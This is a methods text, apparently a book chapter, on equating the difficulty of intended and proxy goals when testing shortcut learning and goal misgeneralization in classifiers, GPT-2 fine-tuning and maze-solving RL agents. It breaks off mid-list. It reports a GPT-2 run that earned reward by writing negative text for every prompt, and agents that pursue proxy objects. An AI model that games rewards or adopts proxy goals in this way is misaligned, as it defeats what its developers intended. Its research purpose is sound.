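A single run can still follow one block entirely, so the average has to come from many seeds. If every run does this, the standard error of the average is 11 percentage points with 20 runs and 5 points with 100. An average far from 50% across many runs suggests a fault in the set-up, such as a data generator that leaks the label into one block.

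The first step fails for networks that treat positions differently. A transformer learns about position in a sequence, and a convolutional network may handle the edge of an image differently from the middle. The experimenter can restore the balance by swapping the blocks' positions in half of the runs.

Symmetry also breaks when λ is below 1, because only the target then always matches the label. Qiu and colleagues calculate that the initial push towards a spurious parity of the same degree is 2λ − 1 times the push towards the target, or 80% of it at λ = 0.9. A pair with equal degrees therefore isn't matched at λ = 0.9, even though the two functions have the same form.

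From the symmetric starting point, the experimenter can change one property at a time. For example, they might lower one block's degree from 5 to 3, then restore it to 5 before doubling that block's amplification. Any lasting shift from 50% then comes from the property that changed. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective (2026)* similarly defines a feature as a shortcut only in relation to another feature in the same data.

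An experiment that uses the same function for both features cannot show whether networks prefer one kind of feature to another. Testing whether networks favour staircases over parities requires comparing different functions, and symmetry no longer guarantees that they are equally hard to learn.

### A calibration from solo learning times

Solo learning times can replace symmetry here. Qiu and colleagues' baseline runs, with λ = 0.5, are single-goal controls in which the rival feature varies independently of the label. An experimenter can run the same control for each candidate feature and pick a pair that takes equally long. In the following invented example, the target is a 5-bit parity, and the figures are average epochs to reach a correlation of 0.95:

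| Degree | Parity alone | Staircase alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 8 |
| 5 | 70 | 18 |
| 7 | 420 | 31 |
| 9 | 2,500 | 46 |
| 11 | Not run | 64 |
| 13 | Not run | 84 |

Matching by degree would pair a parity that takes 70 epochs to learn with a staircase that takes 18, so the parity would be nearly four times as hard by this measure. The staircase closest to the parity in training time has degree 11 and takes 64 epochs, while the next odd degree, 13, takes 84.

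Amplification can close the remaining gap. Suppose that multiplying the staircase's inputs by 0.9 raises its solo time from 64 to 72 epochs. Interpolating between the two gives the scale that should take 70:

1 − 0.1 × (70 − 64) / (72 − 64) = 0.925

The experimenter then trains the staircase alone at a scale of 0.925 to check that it takes about 70 epochs to learn. Qiu and colleagues used 30 runs per setting for some of their learning times and found that parity runs could vary a lot, while staircase runs stayed stable.

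Before using the pair, the experimenter should also look at how each feature gets to 0.95:

| Correlation reached | Parity, degree 5 | Staircase, degree 11, scaled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 64 epochs | 9 epochs |
| 0.5 | 66 epochs | 24 epochs |
| 0.95 | 70 epochs | 70 epochs |

These figures are also invented, but the functions should produce this difference in shape. In a staircase of degree 11, the first bit alone has a correlation of about 0.25 with the feature, so the network makes progress early. With a parity, the network's accuracy stays at chance until it has found nearly all of the bits.

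In ambiguous training, the network would have half-learned the staircase before it learned anything about the parity, and the errors that could teach it the parity would already be shrinking. It would probably rely on the staircase. An experimenter who looked only at the 70-epoch match might report a residual preference for staircases, when the result could come entirely from the network starting to learn the staircase earlier.

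Codelength would reveal this problem because it adds up the loss over the whole learning curve, and the staircase would need fewer bits. The experimenter could lower the staircase's amplification until the codelengths match, but the solo times to 0.95 would then differ. No single setting matches features on both measures when their learning curves have different shapes. It is safer to compare features within one family where the research question allows it. Otherwise, it is safer to run the test twice, once with the pair matched on codelength and once with it matched on solo time. A preference that appears in both runs is much harder to explain by difficulty.

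### Training settings and newer datasets

The time a network takes to learn a feature on its own can depend on the training procedure, so a calibration done with one algorithm or learning rate may not hold for another. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares two common training algorithms, Adam and SGD, on the Boolean data of Qiu and colleagues. The network trained with Adam learned the target feature better and scored higher on the test, while the one trained with SGD relied heavily on the simple spurious feature. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports a similar dependence on the learning rate. Its experiments include pairs of parities of different lengths and an image task of telling moons from stars, in which the spurious feature is the quadrant where the object appears.

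In most constructed datasets, the spurious feature is easier to learn than the intended one. Marty and colleagues also gave their digit images a spurious feature that is harder to learn. Each image comes from one of several "environments", which differ in how colour relates to the label. The image's last column of pixels holds a watermark from that environment's own set of K random patterns. A network that memorizes the patterns can identify the environment and predict the label better than it could from the digit's shape alone, but its predictions may fail in a new environment.

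K, the number of patterns in the watermark bank, sets the difficulty, because a larger bank means more patterns to memorize. Separate noise settings control how predictive each feature is. As intended, networks trained with larger banks needed more training images before they switched from the digit to the watermark. The design can therefore test whether a network avoids a spurious feature only because it is hard to learn.

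### From built features to natural ones

The drawback of this control is that the results may not carry over to natural goals. A parity of five bits has little in common with "report safety faults", and there is no formula from which to calculate a natural goal's degree.

There is some evidence that the Boolean results extend to images. Qiu and colleagues found that networks show a similar learning pattern on the Boolean data and on popular image benchmarks such as Waterbirds, which pastes photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds. They also built image pairs in which the target was to tell trucks from cars. The spurious feature was to tell 0 from 1, 7 from 9, or a dress from a coat, listed from easiest to hardest. As with staircases, the harder spurious features did less harm to the final result. But these pairs only rank the features by difficulty, without measuring how much harder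 one is than the next.

Built features also differ from natural ones in where they appear in the input. Qiu and colleagues point out that their two features occupy completely separate positions, which may not be true of real data. A message about a fire, for example, may be in capitals because it reports a fault, and the same words carry both features. Marty and colleagues note that natural tasks usually have several partly predictive features, so a network may blend them instead of choosing one. That would make results harder to interpret in a test designed to show which of two goals the model adopts.

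Pretraining is probably the largest gap in methods for setting feature difficulty. On the truck-and-car images, Qiu and colleagues found that pretrained networks were less sensitive to the spurious feature's complexity and to how strongly it correlated with the label. On Waterbirds, a network with random initial weights failed to learn the bird features at all. A pretrained network represents many natural features before the experiment starts, so a difficulty setting calibrated on a randomly initialized network doesn't apply to it.

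Adjusting natural images directly is a compromise between the two approaches. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues took Waterbirds images in which the bird predicted the label 99% of the time and changed only how easy the background was to use. They enlarged the bird, removed patches of background, turned the background grey, blurred its fine detail, or added noise. Each change made the networks rely more on the bird when the bird and background indicated different labels. The changes also affected a network pretrained on ordinary photographs, though pretraining altered the size of their effects.

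Adjustments such as resizing the bird keep the natural features and still let the experimenter vary their difficulty. But the bird size at which the bird and the background are equally hard to learn isn't given in advance, so the experimenter has to find it by measuring the difficulty of both features at several sizes, on the same network that will be trained on the ambiguous data.

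## Equating two goals and testing which one the model adopts

Matching the bird and the background in the Waterbirds images is one part of a procedure that is much the same for images, text and games:

1. Measure the difficulty of each goal on the model that will take the test, after checking that the model can learn each goal alone.
2. Equate the two difficulties, or design the experiment so that the difference cancels out.
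3. Train the model on ambiguous data.
4. Test it on cases that contain only one of the two features.
5. Repeat the training and the test with new random seeds, and with several pairs of goals if the claim is about a kind of goal.
6. Report the preference along with the difficulties, the excluded runs and the uncertainty.

The experimenter should finish the first two steps before looking at any preference score. If a model chooses the proxy 80% of the time and the experimenter adjusts the difficulty until that falls to 50%, the model will choose the two goals equally often, but they may not be equally difficult.

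Two studies of language models come close to this procedure. Neither matched its goals in difficulty, but both measured relative codelength for a range of feature pairs and compared it with what the models did. Their numbers are good enough to work through the remaining steps.

### Measuring one feature while the other stays fixed

Both studies sort their examples by which features are present. In one task for GPT-2, the target feature is the word "film" and the spurious feature is an opening "A":

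| Group | Start of the prompt | Target feature | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | A film review: | Yes | Yes |
| Neither | Movie review: | No | No |
| Spurious only | A movie review: | No | Yes |
| Target only | Film review: | Yes | No |

Ambiguous training uses the "both" and "neither" groups, and the disambiguating test uses the other two. A probe trained on the ambiguous groups can't separate the two features, so the studies hold one of them fixed. To measure the target feature, they train the probe to separate "both" from "spurious only". Every prompt in these groups opens with "A", so only "film" distinguishes them. To measure the spurious feature, they train the probe to separate "spurious only" from "neither", since no prompt in those groups contains "film".

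The target's codelength therefore comes from prompts that contain the spurious feature, and the spurious feature's codelength comes from prompts without the target. Lovering and colleagues did this because natural sentences with the target feature alone are often hard to write. They checked the shortcut on artificial number sequences, where all four groups are easy to generate. The order of difficulty of four target features stayed the same, but the codelength for detecting whether a sequence begins and ends with the same number was 398 kilobits when the spurious feature was always present and 607 when it was always absent. That difference would change a relative codelength by about a third, so an experimenter who can generate all four groups should measure each feature both ways.

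Both figures also exceed 200 kilobits, the length needed to send 200,000 yes-or-no labels without a probe. This happened because the classifiers overfitted the small early blocks and then did worse than guessing. Two equal codelengths that high would not show that the goals are equally difficult.

Lovering and colleagues trained the whole model while measuring codelength, instead of freezing the activations. Their figures therefore reflect how hard a feature is to learn as well as how easily a probe can read it.

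Goals with different numbers of possible labels need another adjustment. *MultiContrievers* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) probed language models for a person's gender, with two labels, and occupation, with 28. Without a probe, a gender label takes 1 bit to encode and an occupation label about 4.8, so the raw codelengths are not comparable. The paper divides the codelength without a probe by the codelength with one and calls this ratio compression. An experimenter can match two such goals on compression instead of raw codelength.

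### Twenty grammar tasks

Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained language models, and an older kind of network built on fixed word vectors, to judge whether English sentences are grammatical. The target features were grammatical rules, such as subject-verb agreement, and the spurious features were surface properties such as sentence length, tense or the presence of certain words. In one pair of features, every grammatical training sentence contains "no" or "not". "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical, but "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" is ungrammatical despite containing "not", so a model that relies on negation words misjudges it.

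Each of the 20 tasks had 2,000 training sentences. The researchers replaced between 0.1% and 50% of them with spurious-only sentences, using three seeds at each share. For each task they recorded the smallest share at which the model's F-score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) on the test exceeded 0.99. As they had predicted, models needed fewer spurious-only sentences when the target was relatively easier. The rank correlation between relative codelength and this smallest share was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. Where the target was clearly easier, the models used it even with no spurious-only sentences in training.

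The ratio of the two codelengths usually predicted the evidence needed better than either codelength alone. For BERT, the evidence needed had a correlation of 0.44 with the target's codelength and −0.71 with the spurious feature's. This supports matching the two difficulties rather than, say, always choosing easy targets.

How well the ratio predicts behaviour depends on the outcome measure. In a later summary, Lovering and colleagues correlate the ratio with the average test score instead of the evidence needed. The correlation is then higher for GPT-2 (0.73) than for T5 (0.57), the reverse of the earlier order. Results for the network with fixed word vectors were less clear, partly because it could learn only 11 of the 20 target features in isolation, while BERT and T5 learned all 20.

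These are correlations across tasks that differ in many ways, and Lovering and colleagues say they have not shown that extractability causes a model to use a feature. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues give a reason for caution. In their document retrieval models, gender was much easier to extract than occupation, which suggested that the models might use gender as a shortcut. But when they removed the gender information from the models' representations, the gender bias in the results remained. They conclude that the bias probably came from the queries or the document collection.

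### Six sentiment tasks for GPT-2

In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues tested whether the same pattern holds under reinforcement learning. They started with a GPT-2 model already adapted to film reviews. The model received a short prefix containing the features, followed by the first 16 tokens of a review, and generated the next 48 tokens. The reward was high for positive text when the target feature was present and for negative text when it was absent. A separate sentiment classifier scored the text, and the researchers rescaled the reward to between 0 and 1.

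| Target feature | Spurious feature | Target, bits | Spurious, bits | Relative codelength | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | Opening "-" | 907 | 171 | 0.19 | 50% |
| Rating above 6 out of 10 | The word "review" | 207 | 117 | 0.57 | 5% |
| "film" instead of "movie" | Opening "A" | 174 | 113 | 0.65 | 1% |
| "$", placed after any "#" | "#" | 127 | 169 | 1.33 | None |
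| "$", placed before any "#" | "#" | 107 | 169 | 1.58 | None |
| Opening "-" | Even number of spaces near the start | 159 | 897 | 5.64 | None |

The last column gives the share of spurious-only prompts needed in training before GPT-2 earned a high reward on new prompts of that kind. This share falls as the target gets easier. With no spurious-only prompts in training, the average reward on the disambiguating prompts rose with relative codelength, a correlation that Cruz and colleagues report as statistically significant. They found similar results for four tasks about toxic text, with ratios from 0.29 to 3.42, and for a larger GPT-2. The evidence from the larger model is weaker because they reused the smaller model's codelengths.

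A high reward on spurious-only prompts doesn't establish that the model adopted the target, however. Several rules earn it, as this table of idealized rewards shows:

| The model writes positive text when | Both | Neither | Spurious only | Target only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target is present | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The spurious feature is present | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both features are present | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
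| Either feature is present | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Never | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Spurious-only prompts in training rule out the second and fourth rules, but the rule "both features are present" still fits every training example. This may be why the results on target-only prompts were mixed. More evidence raised the reward on these prompts in the rating task, but in most of the other tasks GPT-2 did not learn the right response to them from the evidence it saw.

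The 50% figure for counting spaces is especially doubtful. In that task, the reward on "both" prompts dropped sharply at high shares of spurious-only prompts, and Cruz and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 had learned to write negative text whatever the prompt. That policy gets full reward on spurious-only prompts without detecting anything. So the column supports a rise from 1% to 5% as the target gets harder, but the 50% may not measure adoption of the target.

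### Four ways to equate the goals

None of the six pairs has a relative codelength of 1, but an experimenter could form new pairs from features that have already been measured. "Film" took 174 bits and "#" took 169, so a task with "film" as the target and "#" as the spurious feature should have a relative codelength near 169 / 174 ≈ 0.97. The experimenter would still have to write the new prompts and measure again, because codelength depends on the surrounding prompts. The opening dash, for example, took 171 bits in one task and 159 in another. Measuring again also reduces the effect of chance, since a search through hundreds of possible pairs will favour those that measurement error happened to bring close to 1.

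Pairs matched for difficulty can be unrepresentative. If intended goals are usually harder than proxies, the matched pairs will combine unusually easy intended goals with unusually hard proxies.

Another option is to adjust the difficulty of one goal by degrees, as with the size of the bird. The company that sorts customer messages could put only the first few words of each message in capitals, adjusting the number until capitals are as hard to detect as safety faults. Because the two goals stay nearly the same while the difficulty changes, a change in the model's choices is better evidence that difficulty affects those choices than a correlation across tasks. For pretrained models, Lovering and colleagues suggest training the model on a related task first to make the target easier to extract. These adjustments may change more than difficulty, since "opens with capitals" is a slightly different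 proxy from "is all in capitals".

The experimenter can also leave the pairs unmatched, test them at many difficulty ratios, fit a curve to the results, and read off the preference where the ratio equals 1. This uses all the pairs, but the estimate depends on the fitted curve.

The last option is to cross the design, so that each kind of goal is the easier one half the time. Suppose the company wants to know whether its classifier favours goals about content over goals about format. These figures are invented:

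| Content goal | Format goal | Codelength of format / content | Follows the content goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a safety fault | All in capitals | 0.5 | 25% |
| Contains the word "refund" | Even number of words | 2 | 85% |

The average is 55%. If the difference in difficulty has an equally large effect in both rows, the effects cancel, and the classifier favors content by about 5 points. This estimate requires reciprocal difficulty ratios, such as 0.5 and 2, and modest gaps in difficulty. At ratios like 0.19 and 5.64, a model might follow the easier feature every time, and the average would then be 50% however strongly the model favored content.

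Comparative psychologists have long faced this choice between equating conditions and varying them. Bitterman (1975), in *The Comparative Analysis of Learning*, asked whether species learn in different ways. A rat and a goldfish may behave differently only because one is hungrier, and he saw no way to make them equally hungry. His alternative was to vary the conditions systematically. Once rewards stop, rats that were rewarded on only some training trials usually keep responding longer than rats that were rewarded on every trial. African mouthbreeders, a kind of fish, showed the opposite pattern both when moderately hungry and when very hungry, so a difference in hunger is an unlikely explanation. Abramson (2023), in *Research Methods in Comparative Psychology*, calls this procedure control by systematic variation.

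Choosing matched pairs and adjusting a dial equate the conditions, while the other two methods vary them. Variation has an advantage when the preference is strong. If a model follows content at every ratio from 0.5 to 2, codelength doesn't explain its preference, even if no single pair is exactly matched. Bitterman's warning about the work involved applies here too, because the number of combinations grows quickly with each added variable. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* quotes the objection that there is "no finite catalogue" of variables that might matter, and answers that some matter much more than others. An experimenter could reasonably match on codelength and then vary one or two things it leaves out, such as the learning rate.

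### Reading the preference at equal difficulty

The six sentiment tasks already cover a range of ratios, so they can show how interpolation works. The first job is to turn reward into a share of choices, because a model that follows the target perfectly may still write text that earns less than 1. Let c be the average reward on the "both" and "neither" prompts, where the two goals agree. If the model controls positive and negative sentiment equally well, it earns about c when it follows the target on a disambiguating prompt and 1 − c when it follows the spurious feature. So

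share that follows the target = (reward − (1 − c)) / (2c − 1)

With c = 0.9 and a disambiguating reward of 0.6, the share is 0.5 / 0.8 ≈ 63%. The disambiguating reward should be the average over spurious-only and target-only prompts. The rewards on the two prompt types also need checking separately, because a model that responds only when both features are present will look undecided on the average.

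In the next table, the relative codelengths are those of Cruz and colleagues and the shares are invented:

| Target feature | Relative codelength | Natural logarithm | Follows the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces | 0.19 | −1.66 | 4% |
| Rating above 6 | 0.57 | −0.56 | 30% |
| "film" | 0.65 | −0.43 | 25% |
| "$" after "#" | 1.33 | 0.29 | 80% |
| "$" before "#" | 1.58 | 0.46 | 60% |
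| Opening "-" | 5.64 | 1.73 | 95% |

The logarithm of the difficulty ratio is 0 when the target and its rival are equally hard. It is equally far from 0, in opposite directions, when the target is twice as hard and when it is half as hard. On the raw scale, those ratios are 2 and 0.5, and 2 is twice as far from 1 as 0.5 is.

The simplest estimate draws a straight line between the nearest task on each side. Equal difficulty lies 0.43 / (0.43 + 0.29) ≈ 60% of the way from "film" to "$" after "#", which gives

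25 + 0.60 × (80 − 25) ≈ 58%

On the raw scale, the same two tasks give 53%. If the experimenter had run only the other "$" task, the logarithmic estimate would be 42%, so changing the neighbour would turn a lean towards the target into a lean away from it.

Using all six tasks is better. A logistic curve assumes that the logarithm of the odds rises in a straight line:

ln(share / (1 − share)) = a + b × ln(relative codelength)

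At equal difficulty the last term is zero, so a alone gives the residual preference. An ordinary least-squares fit to the six points gives a ≈ −0.01 and b ≈ 1.82, so the share at equal difficulty is 1 / (1 + e^0.01) ≈ 50%, with a 95% interval of about 35% to 64%. This interval is too wide to distinguish no residual preference from one of ten points in either direction.

Most of this uncertainty comes from scatter between tasks. Cruz and colleagues give the ratio for "film" as 0.65 ± 0.05 over five probe seeds, and moving it by 0.05 changes the two-task estimate by only about 2 points, so more probe seeds or more test prompts per task would help little. If the scatter stayed the same, narrowing the interval to ±5 points would take about 30 tasks, and tasks with ratios near 1 would be the most useful.

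Even a precise answer would need careful interpretation, because the label "target" makes no difference to the model. Swapping which feature of a pair is called the target turns 25% at a ratio of 0.65 into 75% at 1.54. The six targets (spaces, a rating, a word, two dollar signs and a dash) have nothing in common that a model could prefer. So a share far from 50% at equal difficulty would suggest that codelength doesn't capture some part of the difficulty, or that the sample of tasks was unbalanced. To find a preference for a kind of goal, the experimenter has to give all the targets one shared property and all the spurious features another, such as content for the targets and format for the spurious features.

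### Runs that fail to converge

Cruz and colleagues excluded runs in which GPT-2 earned a low reward on "neither" prompts, because this suggested that training had not reached a good policy. They argue that this matches normal practice, since developers would not use a fine-tuned model that does worse than the original. Because the rule ignores the disambiguating prompts, nobody can use it to pick runs with the desired preference.

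This check still has two weaknesses. A model that always writes negative text earns a high reward on "neither" prompts and passes. Requiring a high reward on "both" prompts as well would catch it. The check can also bias the results if runs heading towards one goal fail more often than runs heading towards the other. Suppose 12 of 20 runs settle on an easy spurious feature and all converge, while 8 head towards a harder target and half of those fail. Excluding the failed runs lowers the target's share from 40% to 25% (4 of 16).

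The experimenter usually can't know which goal a failed run would have adopted, but can put limits on the effect of excluding failed runs. If all four failed runs had adopted the spurious feature, the target's share would be 4 / 20 = 20%. If all four had adopted the target, it would be 8 / 20 = 40%. If the conclusion changes between those limits, the training needs fixing before the test can be very informative. Runs with hard targets will probably fail more often than runs with easy ones, so experimenters should report the number of excluded runs for each task.

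### How close a match has to be

No two measured codelengths are exactly equal, and no fixed percentage is close enough for every experiment. The tolerance depends on how strongly difficulty affects the model's choices. Near 50%, the logistic curve gives a simple approximation:

shift in share ≈ (b / 4) × ln(relative codelength)

With b = 1.82, a ratio of 0.9 lowers the share by about 5 percentage points (0.455 × −0.105). That shift would be tolerable if the residual preference were 30 points, but not if it were 6. An experimenter who tests only one matched pair cannot estimate b, which is a good reason to include a few deliberately mismatched pairs.

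Finding no significant difference between two codelengths does not show that they match, though it is a common way to defend a match. "Film" took 174 ± 12 bits and "#" took 169 ± 9 (± is the standard deviation over five probe seeds), and a t-test finds no significant difference. But the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.89 to 1.06. With the slope above, that allows a shift of anything from 5 points against the target to 3 points in its favour. Fewer seeds would widen the interval and make a non-significant result more likely.

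An equivalence test treats the goals as different in difficulty unless the data show that they match. The experimenter first chooses a margin, for example 0.9 to 1.11, and accepts the match only if the 90% interval for the ratio lies entirely inside it. This is equivalent to two one-sided tests at the 5% level. For "film" and "#", the interval is about 0.903 to 1.044, so the pair narrowly passes. With three seeds and the same spread, the interval would be about 0.87 to 1.08, and the pair would fail. With a 5% margin, the pair would fail even with five seeds.

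Similarly, a test that finds no significant residual preference has not shown that there is none, as the interval of 35% to 64% shows. Bitterman made a similar point about animals. Rats usually work less hard for a poor reward if they have had a better one before, but not in all conditions, so a few failures to find this effect in another species prove little. He considered an absence more plausible if the effect failed to appear across a wider range of conditions. A matched experiment can follow this advice by repeating the test on more pairs.

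The spread over probe seeds also understates the uncertainty if the claim covers more than one trained model. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared 25 BERT models that differed only in their random seeds and found that the extractability of gender and occupation varied widely.

### What to report

A reader needs enough numbers to work out how far a mismatch could explain the result. These are the main ones:

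- both codelengths, the cost of sending the labels without a probe, and the ratio with its interval
- the groups of examples used for each probe, and the margin chosen in advance
- the reward or accuracy on all four groups of test cases, not just a single preference score
- how much the preference changes with difficulty
- the number of runs that failed, for each pair, and the limits they put on the result
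- the spread of preferences over seeds and pairs

The spread across runs matters most to a developer who plans to train and deploy one model, because an average of 50% can come from runs that each follow a single goal.

A complete result for the company's classifier might read as follows, again with invented figures: "In 30 pairs with relative codelengths between 0.93 and 1.07, the classifier followed the content goal in 61% of disambiguating cases (95% interval 54% to 68%). We excluded 12 of 300 runs. Counting them for the format goal lowers the share to 59%, and counting them for the content goal raises it to 63%. A 10% change in relative codelength moves the share by about 5 points." With these figures, the remaining mismatch in codelength could account for at most 3 or 4 of the 11 points above 50%.

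## Matching goals for reinforcement learning agents

Once the company's classifier recognizes a safety fault, it only has to output a label, but an agent that recognizes its goal still has to reach it. The environment can make one goal harder to reach than the other, so matching the goals' codelengths or solo learning times is not enough. In the test, both goals must also be visible, reachable and worth the same effort.

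Each condition can fail while the others hold. Suppose the warehouse robot has to choose between a listed blue crate and an unlisted red one. A shelf might hide the blue crate from its camera, the red crate might block the only aisle to the blue one, or the blue crate might be at the far end of the building. In any of these cases, the robot may well fetch the red crate even if it normally follows the list.

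How much distance matters depends on the reward. In the mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a piece of cheese that takes *d* steps to reach is worth 0.999^(d − 1), so cheese 4 steps away is worth 0.997 and cheese 8 steps away is worth 0.993. Brown and Young's agents earn 1 for reaching their object and lose 0.1 for every step before that, so objects at those distances are worth 0.7 and 0.3 before discounting. This gives Brown and Young's agents a much stronger reason to take whichever object is nearer. Brown and Young place the objects at random, which balances the distances only on average.

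A level can also have no path to a goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues turn about a quarter of the squares into walls at random, which makes the cheese unreachable in around 18% of the levels where it lies in the corner and around 7% of those where it can lie anywhere. They find the shortest path in each level with a standard algorithm and use it to calculate the best possible score. In one environment, the maze contains both cheese and a dish, and reaching either ends the episode, so the algorithm treats the dish as a wall when finding the path to the cheese.

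They use these scores to select training levels, but the same calculation would work for matching difficulty. The experimenter finds the shortest path to the cheese with the dish blocked and the shortest path to the dish with the cheese blocked, then tests the agent only on levels where both paths exist and are about equally long.

### Rebuilding the maze experiment

The original maze experiment failed on visibility, because shrinking the image hid the red line in about half of the levels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek rebuilt it with four changes:

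- They redrew the line and the gem in the eight colours that come from setting red, green and blue each to 0 or 255. A yellow line and a yellow gem now had exactly the same yellow.
- They made every maze 5 by 5 squares, so the shapes remained visible in the shrunken image.
- They removed dead ends, so an agent could always reach one object without crossing the other.
- They let either object end the test episode, with a different reward for each.

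Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a GPU, down from 40 hours, which made it possible to train more than 1,000 agents and test them on more than 10 million episodes. A typical experiment used 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the training levels. Each agent then played the same 1,000 unseen levels.

The redesign equates visibility and access, but not how hard colour and shape are to extract.

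### The accidental-pickup baseline

An agent heading for one object may step on the other by accident, so a full preference for one object measures only about 80% in these mazes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek got this figure from mazes with a yellow line and an invisible object. The agent could not seek the invisible object but still stepped on it in about 20% of episodes.

The baseline also changes how to read scores between 50% and 80%. Let *a* be the accident rate and *p* the share of episodes in which the agent heads for the line. If accidents are equally common in both directions,

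observed share = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a

p = (observed share − a) / (1 − 2a)

With *a* = 0.2, an observed share of 65% means that the agent headed for the line in 0.45 / 0.6 = 75% of episodes, so the raw score understates its preference.

The formula assumes that the agent ignores the object it isn't seeking. Agents trained on a red line sometimes broke this assumption, taking the red line more than 80% of the time when the alternative was a blue or green line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that these agents may have perceived the other lines as walls. An observed share of 92% would give *p* = 120%, an impossible value that is a useful sign that the agent is avoiding the other object.

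The 20% figure applies to these small mazes, and an experimenter with another layout has to measure it again.

Episode length, their measure of competence, needs similar care. An agent that finishes 60% of levels in 4 steps and gets stuck for all 500 steps in the rest has a mean length of about 200 and a median of 4. Such agents were rare in their tests, but reporting both the mean and the median would reveal them. When both objects were invisible, some agents took only 38 steps on average, compared with 96 for a random agent. These agents had probably learned some way of searching the maze, so a short episode doesn't prove that an agent saw its goal.

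### How a colour channel can look like a preference

With the redrawn objects, most of the 100 agents trained on a yellow line still strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line. Several had no preference but remained competent. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line to the gem, while others still went to the gem. With a blue line, some agents were no longer competent.

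If the agents simply went by colour, a green line should be no more attractive than a red one. Their preference for green probably comes from how the network receives the image, which is as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow combines red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line from the red grid, the green grid or both, and training rewards all three methods equally.

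On a black background, an agent that relies on a single channel sees the following:

| Channel | Red line and yellow gem | Green line and yellow gem | Red line and green line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Both objects | Only the gem | Only the red line |
| Green | Only the gem | Both objects | Only the green line |

An agent that relies on the green channel goes to the gem because it can't see the red line. So one object may be invisible to the agent even when the picture shows both clearly, which is the same visibility problem as in the original maze.

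To test this explanation, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds. The red and green lines now gave much more similar results when each was paired with the gem, which suggests that the colours of the original background textures caused part of the difference. When the agents had to choose between a red and a green line, they split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference.

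If the channel explanation is right, agents that prefer the green line to the red one should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. They generally did, but the correlation between the two preferences (R² = 0.56) was weaker than Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected. One agent preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem. It may have learned the shape and also had a weaker preference for green.

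They conclude that whether an agent appeared to go by colour or by shape depended largely on an arbitrary choice of channel, which could change with the random seed. But some of their results don't fit this explanation.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. A red line appears only in the red channel, so they expected no goal misgeneralization. In the test, the agents could reach a yellow line, which had the same shape as the goal, or a red gem, which had the same colour. Both objects appear in the red channel, yet about half of the agents pursued the line and about half pursued the gem. The researchers could not explain this.

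By contrast, a strong preference for colour was very rare among agents trained on a white line. Given a yellow line and a white gem, only one of 512 strongly preferred the gem while remaining highly competent. The yellow line is missing only from the blue channel, so most agents could probably see both objects. Red-trained agents may have behaved differently because a yellow line adds a green signal that a red line lacks. If some of them perceive green lines as walls, they might avoid a yellow line too. A white line contains every colour, so a yellow line adds no new signal for white-trained agents.

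Changing the background can also reduce competence. On a grey background, where the lines are visible in all three channels, the difference between red and green lines disappeared as expected, but many more agents became less competent. Experimenters who improve visibility therefore need to check competence again.

### Giving each object its own channel

The cheese-and-dish maze of Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoids mixed colours by giving the agent a stack of grids that mark positions with ones and zeros. One grid marks the walls, one the mouse, and one the cheese, while *D* grids mark the dish. In training, the cheese usually lies on the dish. The intended goal is to reach the cheese and the proxy goal is to reach the dish.

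With *D* = 1, swapping the cheese and dish grids changes only their order, so the cheese and dish are matched for visibility. The main experiments use *D* = 6, which gives the agent six identical copies of the dish's position. The extra copies were meant to encourage the agent to rely on the dish and to produce a clearer case of goal misgeneralization.

Copying a grid affects how quickly a network learns to respond to it. While the cheese lies on the dish, all seven grids contain the same information, so their weights receive the same updates during training. In a layer that adds up its inputs, the response to the dish alone therefore grows about six times as fast as the response to the cheese alone.

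When Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied *D*, standard training was fairly robust at *D* = 1, even when few training levels separated the cheese from the dish, but it was much more likely to fail with extra copies. The finding that this environment needs about 1% distinguishing levels therefore depends partly on the choice of six copies. Because *D* can be any whole number, an experimenter can vary it to find out how much extra visibility moves an agent towards the proxy.

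### Estimating salience from the agents' choices

An experimenter can also leave the features unequal and estimate how strongly each one affects behaviour. Brown and Young did this with 12 objects, combining three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). They trained one agent on each object, then trained eight copies of each agent further, one on each red or black object. Their main analysis used 108 agents, 12 trained in one stage and 96 in two.

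The tests add green and two new shapes, which makes 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. In the 8 by 8 mazes, each square takes up 16 by 16 pixels in the agent's image and every open square is accessible, so the objects stay visible and reachable.

They first checked whether each agent's choices were consistent enough to summarize by giving every object a score. As with chess ratings, the difference between two objects' scores predicts how often the agent chooses each one. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the preferred object in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This consistency was not guaranteed, because the agents had never trained on such choices.

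Shape influenced the agents more than colour on average, but the influence varied with the particular shape and colour. Crosses had the most influence of any feature, and black, the colour of the walls, had the least. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

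To predict these preferences, Brown and Young use a method they call *latent policy gradients*. It replaces the agent's network of 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, *w*, and simulates how training changes them:

1. A list *f* records which features an object has, such as red and cross.
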